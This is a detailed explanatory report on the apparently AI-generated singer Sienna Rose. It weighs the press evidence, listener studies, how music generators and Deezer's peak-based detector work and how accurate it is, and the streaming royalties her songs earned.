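People had judged Rose by how she sounded and looked until Rolling Stone asked Deezer, whose software had analysed the recordings. Deezer's analysis was the first evidence that didn't depend on anyone's impression. On the same day, Consequence reported that the singer had previously appeared as a redhead with a guitar. Stereogum checked Deezer's album pages for AI tags and read the biography of Rose's collaborator. On 17 January, the BBC added details about the two record companies and interviewed a Deezer scientist about the inaudible errors that music generators leave in recordings.

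Rolling Stone, the BBC and TechRadar all relied on Deezer for the finding about the audio, and many later articles summarised the BBC. The amount of coverage can make the case look stronger than it was, because these reports all drew on one test of the recordings.

The outlets also differed in how sure they were. The A.V. Club said on 14 January that Rose didn't exist. A week later, when more evidence was available, The Star still said it was unclear whether she was AI.

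TechRadar claimed more than its evidence supported. It wrote that Deezer had flagged "all of her content", although the statement it quoted referred to most of her albums. It then treated that statement, which was only about the music, as proof that Rose's "entire existence" was an AI product.

### Clues about the woman

The lack of concerts and interviews proves little by itself. Sault, a British soul and R&B collective of real musicians, released its first albums in 2019, avoided interviews and didn't play a concert until December 2023. The BBC allowed that Rose might also be a real singer avoiding publicity. This explanation became less convincing once the siennarosely videos spread, because a singer in hiding would have little reason to show her face to millions of people and hint at a tour. It could still be right if an impostor ran those accounts.

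A writer for LaineyGossip, a Canadian entertainment site, was more troubled by the missing origin story. Nobody had produced photographs of Rose performing in a local mall, named an act she had opened for or remembered her from high school. The London producer Burial also kept his identity secret for the first few years of his career, but he did not show his face. If Rose's pictures show a real singer, everyone who knows her has kept quiet while strangers argued about whether she exists. That silence is good evidence that the woman in the pictures is not real, and the evidence gets stronger as more people see her face and nobody recognizes her.

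It is much weaker evidence about the recordings, because an act can mislead people about who is performing and still use human singers. The pop duo Milli Vanilli had to return a Grammy in 1990 because other people had sung on their records.

LaineyGossip also called the deactivation of Rose's Instagram account "a huge red flag". A real person might also deactivate her account if thousands of strangers were calling her a fake.

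The speed of the releases is more telling, and is moderately strong evidence that a program made the recordings. NME was right that 45 songs in ten weeks is an implausible pace for most singers, though the American guitarist Buckethead released more than 100 albums in 2015, most of them instrumental. Musicians can also record songs long before releasing them. Sault released five albums on a single day in November 2022, and Rose could likewise have saved up songs for years. But a singer with years of unreleased songs would normally have left some trace, such as an old demo or a former bandmate, and nobody has found one for Rose.

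The uniform portraits are weak evidence that the singer was not real, because musicians often spend months using pictures from a one-day shoot, all with the same lighting and retouching.

Besides the changing painting that iMusician noticed, viewers of the videos pointed out teeth that merged together and hair that moved unnaturally, according to NBC News. These mistakes are harder to explain away, but they help very little in deciding who is singing, because a human musician can release an AI-generated video. In 2024, the director Paul Trillo used OpenAI's video generator Sora to make the video for "The Hardest Part" by the American musician Washed Out.

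### Clues in the music

Many listeners noticed a hiss throughout the songs. iMusician describes it as common in music from Suno and Udio, and people had heard it in the Velvet Sundown's recordings too. Hiss is also common in soul. D'Angelo recorded *Voodoo* (2000), one of the best-known neo-soul albums, on analog tape, which hisses. Other producers add tape noise to digital recordings because they like the sound. Rose's biography advertised the "analog textures" of the 1960s, so a human producer might have added the hiss on purpose.

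Several articles conflated the hiss with Deezer's evidence. The Star put the scientist's explanation directly after the complaint about hiss, although he was describing errors that people cannot hear. Deezer's result therefore doesn't confirm that the hiss came from a music generator.

The complaints about the drums contradict one another. The Star and TechRadar reported that listeners found the beats inconsistent, while IBTimes UK reported that listeners found them too uniform. Either would be normal in this genre. A drum machine repeats a pattern exactly, and the Detroit producer J Dilla became famous for programming drums that fell slightly off the beat. Neo-soul drummers have imitated him ever since. If both regular and irregular beats count as signs of AI, the drums are almost useless as a clue.

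Bland lyrics are also weak evidence that a singer is AI-generated. Professional songwriters often keep love songs vague so that more people can relate to them. Lyrics also reveal little about how a recording was made, because a human can sing words written by ChatGPT, and Xania Monet's songs use a music generator to sing words written by a human.

The British broadcaster Gemma Cairney made the most specific musical objection. LaineyGossip quotes her as finding some of the "soul in the soul missing", and explains that Rose keeps to the melody even near the end of a song, where soul singers usually improvise. That is a fair description of the genre, but Sade built a long career on restrained singing, and so did Norah Jones, to whom people often compare Rose. One song sung this way is not evidence that a singer is AI-generated, though 45 songs without a single departure from the melody would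 be more surprising. Nobody seems to have checked the catalogue for this.

How confident a listener should be after noticing any of these signs depends on how common AI-generated songs are to begin with. Deezer (2025) reported that they made up 34% of the new tracks it received but only about 0.5% of plays. If a particular kind of hiss were ten times as common in AI-generated songs as in human ones, hearing it would raise the probability that a random new upload was AI-generated from 34% to 84%, but for a random song that somebody was playing, the probability would rise from 0.5% to only about 5%. Rose's songs were new uploads that millions of people were playing, so they fell somewhere between these two cases.

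The lack of concerts, interviews and a public past shouldn't count as three separate pieces of evidence, because an anonymous studio project would lack all three for the same reason. Without Deezer's analysis, the case that the recordings were AI-generated would have rested mainly on the release rate and several weak signs.

### How well people recognise AI-generated songs

Many articles about AI music repeat that 97% of people can't tell it from human music. The number comes from a survey that the polling company Ipsos ran for Deezer in October 2025. It asked 9,000 adults in eight countries to listen to three tracks online and decide whether each was fully AI-generated. Two of the tracks were. TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can’t tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025) describes all three as rock and says the human one came from a 1970 album by the British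 band Juicy Lucy.

O'Brien explains in *97 percent of people struggle to identify AI music* that participants failed unless they classified all three tracks correctly, so someone who got two right counted as unable to tell the difference. Even a fairly good listener, with a 75% chance of being right about each track, would fail this test more often than not.

The participants also did worse than if they had guessed. If they had tossed a coin for each track, about 12.5% would have got all three right, but only 3% did. Something about the tracks must have misled them, unless many answered that they didn't know.

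A 3% pass rate could mean that participants were wrong about most of the tracks. It could also mean that 90% of them recognised each of two tracks but only 4% recognised the third, in which case 61% of all the answers would have been correct. Deezer's announcement doesn't break the results down by track, so it's impossible to say which is closer to the truth.

O'Brien obtained the tracks from Deezer and played them to ten people. One person got all three right, and 43% of the individual answers were correct, a little below chance. Several people told him that one song was so obviously AI that they suspected a trick and called it human. With ten listeners this is only an anecdote, but it shows how people who hear the difference can still give wrong answers on a test.

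A more careful experiment, *Echoes of Humanity* (Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues, 2025), paired songs that Suno users had posted on Reddit with human recordings from a dataset compiled in 2019, before Suno existed. Some pairs were random, and others were closely matched in genre and sound. The researchers analysed answers from 308 people, after excluding anyone who failed an attention check or already knew one of the songs.

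Listeners asked to pick the AI-generated song from a random pair were right 53% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. When the two songs were similar, they were right 66% of the time, and 75% when the songs had lyrics. This is probably because two songs in the same style differ in fewer other ways, so an artificial voice stands out more.

These percentages leave out people who answered that both songs were AI, that neither was, or that they couldn't decide. All of those answers were wrong, since every pair contained exactly one AI-generated song. With those answers included, participants answered only 34% of the questions correctly.

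People who had played an instrument for more than ten years did better, as did those who already knew about AI music services. Listeners commented on the voice, the sound and technical quality more often when they answered correctly, so the Reddit user who found Rose's vocals robotic was at least paying attention to a useful feature.

Olivia Dean's fans were in some ways well placed to recognize Rose as AI, because Spotify played them her songs right after similar human ones. But unlike the study's participants, they had not been told that one of the singers might be AI. The study's matched pairs also included no soul music, and Suno has improved since. Scientific American's *Can AI Music Ever Feel Human?* notes that a more advanced model was already available when the study came out.

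Musical training doesn't always help much. In *From perceptual rule transformation to listener attribution judgments*, Chang and Jing (2026) asked 71 musically trained people whether melodies came from a human, an AI or both together. Their answers were only very weakly related to the melodies' actual origin. Bare melodies lack the vocals that gave listeners their best clues in the Suno experiment, so musicians would probably do better with a complete song.

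The experiments help explain why millions of people played Rose's songs without suspecting anything. They are also a reason for caution about listeners who said they had known at once. Some had probably heard real signs of AI in the music, but others had already read that she was AI.

### How listeners reacted

One TikTok user played Rose's songs after hearing the theories about her and wrote, "I just listened to her and I am heartbroken." Others were angry, many of them more about the concealment than the music. A user quoted by IBTimes UK argued that AI acts depend on audiences not realising what they are, and wanted a warning on album covers like the "Parental Advisory" sticker. LaineyGossip's writer thought the songs "pretty decent" at first listen, but resented having to investigate whether a singer was a person.

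Well before Rose became famous, 80% of respondents to the Deezer survey wanted fully AI-generated music to be clearly labeled, and 52% felt uncomfortable about not being able to tell it from human-made music.

Weeks after the reports, iMusician found that fans and even some artists were still liking and sharing posts from Rose's Instagram account.

### Whether an AI tag changes how a song sounds

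Some people said that Rose's music sounded soulless once they knew it was AI-generated. Psychologists can test whether this knowledge affects listeners' judgments by playing everyone the same recording, telling some that it is by a human and others that it is by an AI, and asking them to rate it. Any difference between the two groups' ratings must come from what they were told.

*Human–AI emotional resonance in generative music* (He and Sun, 2026) reviews 18 studies of how people respond to AI music. In one, 120 people watched classical piano performances that sounded identical but were attributed to either a human pianist or an autonomous AI piano. They liked the music less and found it less engaging when they believed the AI was playing.

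An experiment with pop songs found no such general penalty. Its 64 participants heard eight AI-generated songs that were randomly described as made by AI or by humans. Most ratings didn't differ between the two descriptions, but the songs described as AI scored higher for positive emotion. These songs resemble Rose's more than a piano recital does, but the sample was small and all the songs came from one music generator.

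Genre may explain part of the disagreement. Another set of experiments in He and Sun's review found that describing music as AI-made hurt classical pieces that sounded human, but often made little difference to electronic music. Listeners may object more when they expect a human performer's feelings to matter. If so, the description should hurt soul more than most pop, because soul audiences expect the singer to mean what she sings, but none of the 18 studies appears to have tested soul.

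Believing that music is AI-generated can also change what people imagine while listening. The experiments in *Is there a “mind” behind the music?* used instrumental pieces, some by humans and some by a program. Participants imagined fewer and less engaging stories when they thought an AI had composed a piece, whether or not it had. Rose's lyrics supply some of the story, but a listener who had pictured a woman singing about her own heartbreak would have to give up that picture, and this loss might be what people meant by "soulless".

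Most of these participants heard short excerpts once, while some of Rose's fans had liked her music for weeks before learning that she was AI-generated. Those fans had also believed she was a real person, so their disappointment may have come from the deception as much as from the use of AI.

People may also overestimate how strongly they will react to AI-generated music. In the Deezer survey, 40% of streaming users said they would skip it without listening. But in consumer experiments that He and Sun describe, resistance weakened once people heard the songs, although they remained somewhat reluctant to endorse them. A listener might therefore leave "Into the Blue" playing but not recommend it to a friend.

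## How AI songs are made and how Deezer detects them

Deezer's software flagged most of Sienna Rose's albums as AI-generated. It measures faint traces that music generators leave in the audio at the last stage of making a song. The strength of this evidence depends on where the traces come from and how often the software mistakes a human recording for an AI-generated one.

### From a prompt to a recording

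A digital recording is a long list of numbers. At CD quality it stores the height of the sound wave 44,100 times a second, so a three-minute song has about 7.9 million numbers in each stereo channel. A program that generated them one at a time would have to use data from millions of numbers earlier to repeat a chorus. Most music generators therefore first produce a much shorter, compressed version of the song, then expand it into sound.

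*AI-Generated Music Detection and its Challenges* (Afchar, Meseguer-Brocal and Hennequin, 2025), the first detection paper from Deezer's researchers, divides a typical generator into two parts. An autoencoder converts sound to and from a compressed form, and a second model composes songs in that form. Developers train the autoencoder on existing recordings. Its encoder compresses a recording, its decoder rebuilds it, and training gradually reduces the difference between the original and the copy. To make a new song, a generator needs only the composing model and the decoder.

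One version of Encodec, an autoencoder from Meta, turns every 320 samples of a recording into one step. At 48,000 samples a second, this makes 150 steps a second, or 27,000 for a three-minute song. Encodec describes each step with several codes, each the number of an entry in a table of learned sound patterns. The first code gives a rough match, and the others correct the remaining error.

Suppose someone types "slow neo-soul ballad about rain" and adds a few verses. The generator converts both texts into numbers that guide the composing model. Some models, such as Meta's MusicGen, then predict the codes in order, much as a chatbot predicts words. The model calculates how likely each possible next code is, given the text and the codes so far, and picks one of the more likely ones at random. It repeats this until the song ends. Because the choice is random, the same prompt produces a different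 song each time.

Other models, such as Stable Audio Open, make songs by removing noise. During training, developers add random noise to compressed songs, and the model learns to remove it. To make a new song, the model starts with pure noise and removes a little at a time, guided by the text, until the compressed form of a song remains. It works on the whole song at once instead of from beginning to end.

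With either method, the decoder then expands the result into a waveform, the list of numbers that a loudspeaker can play. The voice, guitar and drums often leave the decoder already mixed, so a separate recording of the singing may never have existed.

### What Suno and Udio have disclosed

Outsiders can't inspect the models that Suno and Udio sell access to. But in 2023 Suno publicly released an earlier program, Bark, which mainly produces speech. Bark predicts codes that Encodec turns into sound. Afchar and colleagues note that Chirp, Suno's later music model, is closed, so it may or may not work the same way.

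Udio's design is also unknown. In *A Fourier Explanation of AI-music Artifacts* (2025), Deezer's researchers guessed that Udio had changed its model between two versions, because their detector recognised one and often missed the other. Suno has said more about its training data than about its models. In a 2024 court filing, it acknowledged training on essentially all the music files of reasonable quality on the open internet.

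The press reports on Rose don't name the software that made her songs. Gabriel Meseguer-Brocal, a Deezer scientist, told the BBC that the errors in an AI-generated song form a "unique signature" that identifies the software used, according to the report reprinted by FBC News. Deezer may therefore know which software produced "Into the Blue".

### Why decoders leave regular peaks

Any sound can be broken down into pure tones. A frequency spectrum is a graph of how strong each tone is, from the lowest frequency to the highest. Music usually has most of its energy at low frequencies and progressively less at higher ones. Many decoders add small, regularly spaced peaks to the spectrum, and *A Fourier Explanation of AI-music Artifacts* explains mathematically why this happens.

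The peaks come from upsampling, in which a layer of the decoder turns a short list of numbers into a longer one. For example, the last layer might receive 5,512.5 values a second and have to produce 44,100, eight times as many. A common type of layer first puts seven zeros after every value, then fills the gaps by replacing each number with a weighted sum of its neighbours.

The values that reach the layer usually have an average above or below zero. In the simplest case, they are all 3. After the first step, the list is 3, seven zeros, 3, seven zeros, and so on, a pulse that repeats 5,512.5 times a second. A regular pulse contains tones at its own rate and at every multiple of it. The spectrum therefore has five peaks, at 0 Hz (the constant part of the signal), 5,512.5 Hz, 11,025 Hz, 16,537.5 Hz and 22,050 Hz, the highest frequency that the file can hold.

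The second step weakens the peaks but is very unlikely to remove them, because the layer's eight weights come from training and would have to be exactly equal. That would copy the 3 into every gap and restore a constant signal. Slightly unequal weights might instead give 3.02, 2.99, 3.01 and so on, in a pattern that repeats every eight samples. The peaks are then much weaker but still at the same frequencies.

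Decoders usually have several such layers, and each one copies the peaks left by the layers before it. The 48,000 Hz version of Encodec has four, which lengthen the signal by factors of 8, 5, 4 and 2, or 320 in total. In theory this gives 161 peaks, one every 150 Hz from 0 to 24,000 Hz.

The positions of the peaks depend on the decoder's design, not on the music it learned from. To check this, the researchers trained a decoder called DAC four times, using three music collections and, for one of them, two random starting points. The peaks differed slightly in height but appeared in the same places every time. So a company can't remove them by training the same decoder on better recordings.

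The peaks therefore identify a type of decoder more reliably than they identify a product. MusicGen and MAGNeT, another generator from Meta, use the same version of Encodec, so they should leave peaks in the same places.

### How the peaks differ from the hiss

The BBC wrote that generators leave a hiss partly because they start with white noise, and that this quirk lets Deezer flag AI songs. The first claim could be true of generators that refine noise, but it wouldn't explain hiss from generators that predict codes. In the second claim, the BBC confuses two different things.

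Hiss spreads across a wide range of frequencies, while each peak covers a very narrow one. The method in *A Fourier Explanation of AI-music Artifacts* averages the spectrum over several minutes, so individual notes blur into a smooth slope. It then subtracts the slope and keeps only what rises above it, usually between 5,000 and 16,000 Hz. A steady hiss raises the whole slope, so the subtraction removes most of it. Tape noise should therefore not get a human soul record flagged as AI-generated.

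According to the paper, upsampling can also produce an audible hiss. The hiss and the peaks may therefore have the same cause in some generators.

The method's final step is a logistic regression, a simple formula that gives each frequency a weight and adds up the results. In the worked example, the peaks at 5,512.5 and 11,025 Hz would count towards a flag, but the one at 16,537.5 Hz would fall outside the range.

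### How often the detectors are right

Afchar and colleagues wanted a test that software could pass only by recognising a decoder. If the human songs had been mostly classical and the AI-generated ones mostly pop, a program could have scored well by telling the genres apart. They therefore ran each of 25,000 tracks from the Free Music Archive, an open collection of human music, through nine decoder settings. Every copy had the same music and bitrate as the original.

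Their best model classified 99.8% of the excerpts correctly, although each lasted less than a second. It misclassified 0.3% of the human excerpts as decoder output. It also detected 99.9% of 2,500 excerpts from songs that MusicGen had generated from text prompts. The model's training data included no MusicGen songs, but it did include output from Encodec, and MusicGen uses a version of Encodec.

The peak-based method did even better with commercial generators, recognising every test song from Suno v3.5 and Udio 130 and wrongly flagging only 0.03% of human tracks. This test was less careful, because the AI-generated and human songs came from unrelated collections whose other differences could have helped the detector. Still, the collections are less likely to differ by accident in the narrow, evenly spaced peaks the detector uses than in genre.

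Suno v3.5 was already old when Rose appeared. Dugelay, Barand and colleagues (2026) used Suno v5, which came out in September 2025, the same month as Rose's first EP. Their paper, *Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection*, has two Deezer co-authors. They retrained the peak method on unaltered songs, half from Suno v5 and half by humans. When they tested it on similar songs, 99.9% of the songs it flagged were AI-generated. If Rose's operator used Suno that autumn, the method should have worked on her songs too.

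Deezer's published peak method did less well in an outside test, *MUSEBENCH* (Liu, Meerza and colleagues, 2026), which used a collection of 361,000 tracks to train and test nine detectors and to test two commercial ones. The method missed 2.8% of the AI-generated music and wrongly flagged 2.0% of the human music. On a separate set of 8,672 human tracks from before 2010, it wrongly flagged 5.6%.

That was still the best result on the older music among the nine research detectors. One detector that was almost perfect in the main test wrongly flagged 72% of these tracks, so a high score on familiar material can be very misleading. The tests also used ten-second excerpts, which put a method that needs several minutes to average the melody away at a disadvantage.

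None of these results directly measures the tool that flagged Rose. Afchar, Meseguer-Brocal and colleagues (2025) explain in *AI-Music Detection*, the notes published with their code, that Deezer's tool combines the peak method with other layers that the paper leaves out, and that its results can differ significantly from the paper's. According to SoundGuys, Deezer trained the tool on 94 million songs, far more than any of the academic tests used.

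Deezer's *How much AI music is there in your playlists?* (2026) gives the company's own error rates for its detection tool, which may miss 2 in every 1,000 AI-generated tracks and wrongly flag fewer than 1 in 10,000 human songs. Deezer's *Detect AI music*, a sales page aimed at other companies, also gives a false-positive rate below 0.01%.

| Test | Human music wrongly flagged | AI-generated music missed |
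|---|---:|---:|
| Afchar and colleagues, familiar decoders | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| *A Fourier Explanation of AI-music Artifacts*, Suno v3.5 and Udio 130 | 0.03% | 0% |
| Liu and colleagues, ten generators | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Liu and colleagues, human music from before 2010 | 5.6% | not applicable |
| Deezer, stated rates for its own tool | under 0.01% | 0.2% |

Deezer's stated false-positive rate is at least 200 times lower than the 2.0% in the outside test. Extra layers, more training data and the use of whole songs instead of excerpts could explain much of the gap. But neither page describes the songs Deezer used to measure its rate, so outsiders can't check it. In 2025, Deezer's own researchers similarly complained that nobody could verify the high scores claimed for commercial detectors.

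Even with an error rate of 1 in 10,000, Deezer's tool would wrongly flag up to nine tracks a day. In January 2026, Deezer (2026) said that AI-generated tracks made up roughly 39% of its daily uploads, or more than 60,000 a day, which leaves about 94,000 other tracks. Because Deezer drops flagged songs from its recommendations, a human musician whose song is wrongly flagged could lose listeners. Dugelay and colleagues recommend that a person review the evidence before a company acts on a score.

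### Songs from unfamiliar generators

Detectors do much worse on audio from decoders they weren't trained on. Afchar and colleagues trained their model on one decoder at a time and tested it on the others. It usually detected audio from the same decoder with different settings, but almost never from a different family of decoders. The software seems to look for traces of the decoders it was trained on and to classify a song as human when it finds none.

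A song without a flag may therefore still be AI-generated. Wrongly flagging a human recording is less likely, because the recording would have to contain something that resembles a known decoder's traces, but the 5.6% result for older music shows that it can happen.

The peak method recognised 99.9% of songs from Suno v2, a version it was not trained on, but only 39.83% from Udio 32. Liu and colleagues found similarly uneven results when they left one generator at a time out of training. The method missed only 1.7% of Suno's songs, but 61% of Udio's and 97% of those from Google's Lyria RealTime.

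They suggest that detectors transfer well between some generators because those generators learned from the same music. For the peak method, a shared decoder explains this better. Their examples include MusicGen and MAGNeT, which share a decoder, and in the experiment with DAC, changing the training music did not move the peaks.

Deezer has to keep retraining its tool for this reason. In an Associated Press report carried by Value the Markets, *Music streaming service Deezer adds AI song tags in fight against fraud*, its chief executive, Alexis Lanternier, described how the company generates songs with the same programs that operators use, and said, "you have to update your tool every day". Generating its own songs gives Deezer an almost unlimited supply of examples from any generator open to the public.

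Songs from private or little-known generators are harder to detect. In August 2025, an NPR report on GBH said Deezer's tool could detect songs only from certain programs. By June 2026, Deezer (2026) reported significant progress in detecting AI-generated music without examples from the program that made it, but gave no figures. Altering a recording after generating it also sometimes lets it escape detection.

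### What Deezer found in Rose's catalogue

Deezer told the BBC that many of Rose's albums and songs on its service were "detected and flagged". It told TechRadar that this applied to "the majority of Sienna Rose's albums". Deezer didn't give a number of songs in either statement. An album can carry Deezer's notice even if only some of its tracks are AI-generated, so a majority of her albums may not be a majority of her songs.

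If Deezer's error rates are right, even one flag is strong evidence that a song is AI-generated. When 39% of new uploads are AI-generated, a flag on a random upload has a 99.98% chance of being correct. AI-generated songs get only about 0.5% of streams, but a flag on the song in a random stream still has a 98% chance of being correct. With the error rates that Liu and colleagues measured, the chances fall to 97% for the upload and 20% for the stream. A single flag on a popular song would then probably be wrong, so it matters that Deezer flagged many of Rose's songs.

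If Rose were a human singer who had recorded all 45 songs in the BBC's count, the expected number of false flags at Deezer's stated rate would be less than 45 × 0.0001, or 0.0045. Deezer would have to check more than 220 catalogues of this size to expect one false flag.

The outside test gives more reason for caution. At a false-flag rate of 2.0%, a human catalogue of 45 songs would have 0.9 false flags on average, and roughly one such catalogue in 4,000 would have six or more. At 5.6%, the average would be about 2.5, and one catalogue in 25 would have six or more. Thirty false flags would be practically impossible at either rate. Deezer's finding would be much easier to judge if we knew how many songs it flagged.

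These calculations treat every song as an independent test, which is probably wrong for songs by one artist. A singer may use the same microphone, studio and mixing software for a whole album, and a studio can leave the same trace on every song. Old television screens, for instance, gave off a whistle at about 15,700 Hz that got into many recordings made near them, although a single whistle doesn't look like a row of decoder peaks.

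Modern software is a more realistic cause of false positives. If a human singer's producer cleaned up each track with a program that contains an upsampling layer, all 45 songs might have similar peaks and be wrongly flagged for the same reason. In the extreme case, the chance of wrongly flagging the whole catalogue is about the same as for one song, which is still below 1 in 10,000 by Deezer's figures.

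Reporters asked Deezer about Rose because listeners were already suspicious. Deezer didn't pick her out of a long list of flagged artists. This also makes a false flag less likely, since it would have had to fall by coincidence on someone who already looked like an AI act.

The albums that Deezer did not flag are harder to explain. If a familiar generator had made all 45 songs, the tool should have missed an average of only about 0.09 songs, and every album should have a flag. Perhaps the operator used a different program for some albums, such as those released under the redhead's picture. The unflagged albums could also belong to another artist with the same name, or Deezer may have worded its claim cautiously. The AI tags don't settle this, since *Music streaming platforms failed to label AI-generated songs, leaked report shows* (Lee, 2026) reported in December that Rose had no tag on Deezer.

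### What a flag cannot show

The fake recordings in the first Deezer experiment were human performances that had passed through a decoder. The software learned to recognise the decoder and had no information about who wrote or played the music. A flag on "Into the Blue" therefore does not show who wrote the lyrics or the melody.

Someone may have sung the song first. Suno lets users upload a recording and generate a new version in another style. If a woman sang a demo and Suno replaced her voice, Deezer would be right to flag the released version as AI-generated, even though it was based on a human performance.

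A detector's score also doesn't measure how much of a song is AI-generated. Afchar and colleagues warn against reading it as a percentage and list recordings that mix human and AI-generated parts as an unsolved problem. When Liu and colleagues tested the peak method on human tracks that a generator had remixed, it missed 37% of them. Deezer's advertised accuracy of 99.8% applies only to music that is entirely AI-generated.

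Deezer's detector could therefore flag a song with a human voice over an AI-generated backing track, because the backing alone would contain the peaks. This explanation is unlikely for Rose's songs, since Deezer calls her albums AI-generated and no singer has come forward to say otherwise. Extracting the voice and testing it alone might not settle the question, because programs that separate voices from instruments can leave their own upsampling traces. The operator's project files, or their account history with a music generator, would be much better evidence.

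## What the songs earned and who paid for it

Spotify sets aside about two-thirds of its music revenue, from subscriptions and advertising, and divides that money according to how often people play each song, rather than paying a fixed price per play. Plays of "Into the Blue" are paid from the same pool as plays of an Olivia Dean song.

### How Spotify divides the money

About four-fifths of the pool goes to the owners of recordings, according to Spotify, and the rest to songwriters and their publishers. For one country in one month, the recording payment is:

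payment = recording pool × (rightsholder's plays ÷ all eligible plays)

Suppose Spotify makes $30 million from music in a small country in one month. It sets aside $20 million of that, including $16 million for recordings. Listeners there play songs 4 billion times, and 2 million of those plays are of Rose's songs. Her songs account for 0.05% of plays, so the company that delivered them receives 0.05% of the recording money, which is $8,000, or $0.004 a play. If people listened twice as much to everyone else and revenue stayed the same, her 2 million plays would earn only about $4,000.

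According to Spotify's *Track monetization eligibility*, a recording enters this calculation only if it had at least 1,000 plays in the previous 12 months. It also needs a minimum number of different listeners, which Spotify keeps secret to prevent cheating. "Into the Blue" had about 12 million plays by March, but some of Rose's lesser-known songs may have earned nothing. Before the rule took effect in April 2024, tracks with 1 to 1,000 plays a year earned an average of three cents a month. Spotify also pays nothing for plays that it identifies as artificial.

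The operator may not receive the full $8,000. Under a simple distribution deal, an artist keeps nearly everything after fees, while a traditional record company usually takes more than half. If a distributor kept 15% and a record company took half of the remainder, the operator would get $3,400. Such a split could matter for the songs credited to Broke. However, Rose's contracts aren't public, and Spotify says it has no knowledge of such agreements.

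The recipient of the money is also unknown. Geo News' *Who's Sienna Rose?*, which draws on the Daily Mail and The Sun, says the name behind Rose on Spotify is Robert Lancaster but gives no further details. The name could be a songwriting credit or a pseudonym, and nobody appears to have confirmed it. The article also repeats The Sun's claim that the same person created a reggae act it calls Babylon Burn, apparently Rose's collaborator Let Babylon Burn. If so, Rose's songs were only part of that person's income.

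### Three estimates of Rose's income

The BBC, in a report that FBC News reprinted, estimated that Rose's music was making £2,000 a week. Geo News reported £2,000 a day. Frantz wrote that Nostalgic Records would make more than $1 million from her music in 2026 if she stayed as popular. None of them explained the calculation. The first two figures differ only in the time period, so one may be a misreading of the other.

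To test them, we need an average payment per play. Relix's *Spotify Announce Record-Breaking Royalty Payouts in 2026 Loud & Clear Report* (2026) puts Spotify's average at roughly $0.003 to $0.005. The table uses the midpoint, $0.004, and the BBC's exchange rate of $1 million to £750,000.

| Estimate | Income per year | Plays needed per year | Plays needed per day |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| BBC, £2,000 a week | £104,000 ($139,000) | 35 million | 95,000 |
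| Geo News, £2,000 a day | £730,000 ($973,000) | 243 million | 667,000 |
| Frantz, $1 million a year | £750,000 ($1 million) | 250 million | 685,000 |

Earning the BBC's estimate would take 28 to 46 million plays a year at the per-stream rates in Relix's range, and earning Frantz's would take 200 to 333 million. The midpoint of Relix's range may be slightly high. *Indie Artists Made $3.41 Per 1,000 Streams in 2024, Report Finds* (LaPierre, 2025) gives an average of $0.0034 per stream across streaming services, calculated by the music finance company Duetti.

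The BBC's figure looks low for January. Rose had 2.7 million monthly listeners on 14 January. Even if each had played only one song once in the previous 28 days, that would be 675,000 plays a week, worth about £2,000. "Into the Blue" alone then averaged about 145,000 plays a day until 6 March, which would have earned around £3,000 a week.

Play counts for the other songs are incomplete. Rude Vulture's *AI Artist Goes Viral Until Fans Realize She Never Existed* reports seven million plays for "Into the Blue" and nearly three million each for "Safe With You" and "Breathe Again". If their daily plays kept those proportions, the three songs together had about 270,000 plays a day in the weeks before 6 March and earned roughly £5,700 a week. To reach £2,000 a day, the rest of the catalogue would have needed another 400,000 plays a day, or about 9,500 per song. That is possible, since one of those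 songs was the chart hit "Where Your Warmth Begins".

Money from other services could also close the gap. Spotify's *The Takeaways* estimates that artists who make at least $100,000 a year on Spotify make about three times as much across all services. If this applied to Rose, £2,000 a day would be quite plausible for her best weeks. The estimate may not apply to her, because Deezer, for one, doesn't recommend AI-generated songs.

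Neither of the larger estimates could hold for a whole year of Spotify earnings, because the audience shrank. With September's 438,000 monthly listeners, £2,000 a day would have required about 43 plays per listener in 28 days, and £2,000 a week would have required about six. In February, the three songs with known counts got about two plays per listener.

We can roughly estimate her 2026 earnings by assuming that her audience fell steadily from four million in February to September's level and then stayed there. At two plays per listener per month, she would have had about 40 million plays and earned $160,000 (£120,000), which is close to the BBC's figure for a year. Including the songs without published counts could double that total, but it would still be far below £730,000.

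Rose probably didn't make $1 million a year, although an AI act may be able to. Kapwing's *The Most Streamed and Top-Earning AI Music Artists* ranks the blues singer Enlly Blue as the highest-earning AI act on Spotify, with estimated total earnings of $380,800 from 95.2 million plays. But 404 Media's *Spotify's AI Problem Is So Bad Random People Are Stepping In* cites an estimate from the tracking site SoullessMusic that an act called mikeeysmind makes $1.5 million a year.

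### The cost of an AI act and a human one

The BBC described the cost of launching an act like Rose as "practically zero". Suno's Pro plan, which allows commercial use, cost $10 a month in 2025 and covered up to 500 songs. At $0.004 a play, 30,000 plays would pay for a year's subscription, and "Into the Blue" was getting that many about every five hours in February. The operator may have spent much more on videos or promotion, but any such spending is not public.

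For comparison, the BBC noted that K-pop companies invest an average of $1 million a year in each member of a group. K-pop is unusually expensive because of its long training and elaborate choreography, so this comparison exaggerates the difference. IFPI, the record industry's trade body, estimated in 2016 that a record company spent $500,000 to $2 million to establish a new artist in a major market. At $0.004 a play, recovering $500,000 from Spotify alone would take 125 million plays, before anyone takes a cut.

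An independent soul singer can record at home for far less than that, but it still takes time. *The Canary in the Coal Mine* (2025) contrasts the days or weeks that a human song can take with the nearly instant output of a music generator, and points out that both earn the same royalties. An operator can therefore release many songs that fail and lose little time, while a human singer can lose a year's work on an album that nobody plays.

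Most AI-generated songs earn little. *An Empirical Analysis of AI Slop in Music Streaming* (Wu, Passananti and colleagues, 2026) examined AI-generated songs on Spotify. Nearly 93% had fewer than 1,000 plays, according to Rareform Audio's *AI Music Slop*, which summarises the study. Only 1,632 tracks, or 0.27%, made more than $1,000 between January and May 2026. "Into the Blue" would have made about $28,000 in seven weeks of that period, so Rose's income is a poor guide to what a typical operator can expect.

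### How the money comes out of other musicians' share

In February 2026, several artists' rights groups published an open letter called "Say No To Suno". Michigan Public quotes its claim that AI content "dilutes the royalty pools of legitimate artists". The arithmetic supports this claim, because subscribers pay the same monthly fee whether or not they play Rose. Her songs therefore add almost nothing to the pool, and any royalties they earn leave less for other artists.

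This is true even if people play human musicians as much as before. Suppose people play human songs 1,000 times in a month and the pool is $4. If they also play AI-generated songs 10 times, the human share falls to $3.96, the same as if those 10 plays had replaced human ones. Human musicians would avoid a loss only if AI-generated music brought in enough new subscribers or advertising to cover its royalties.

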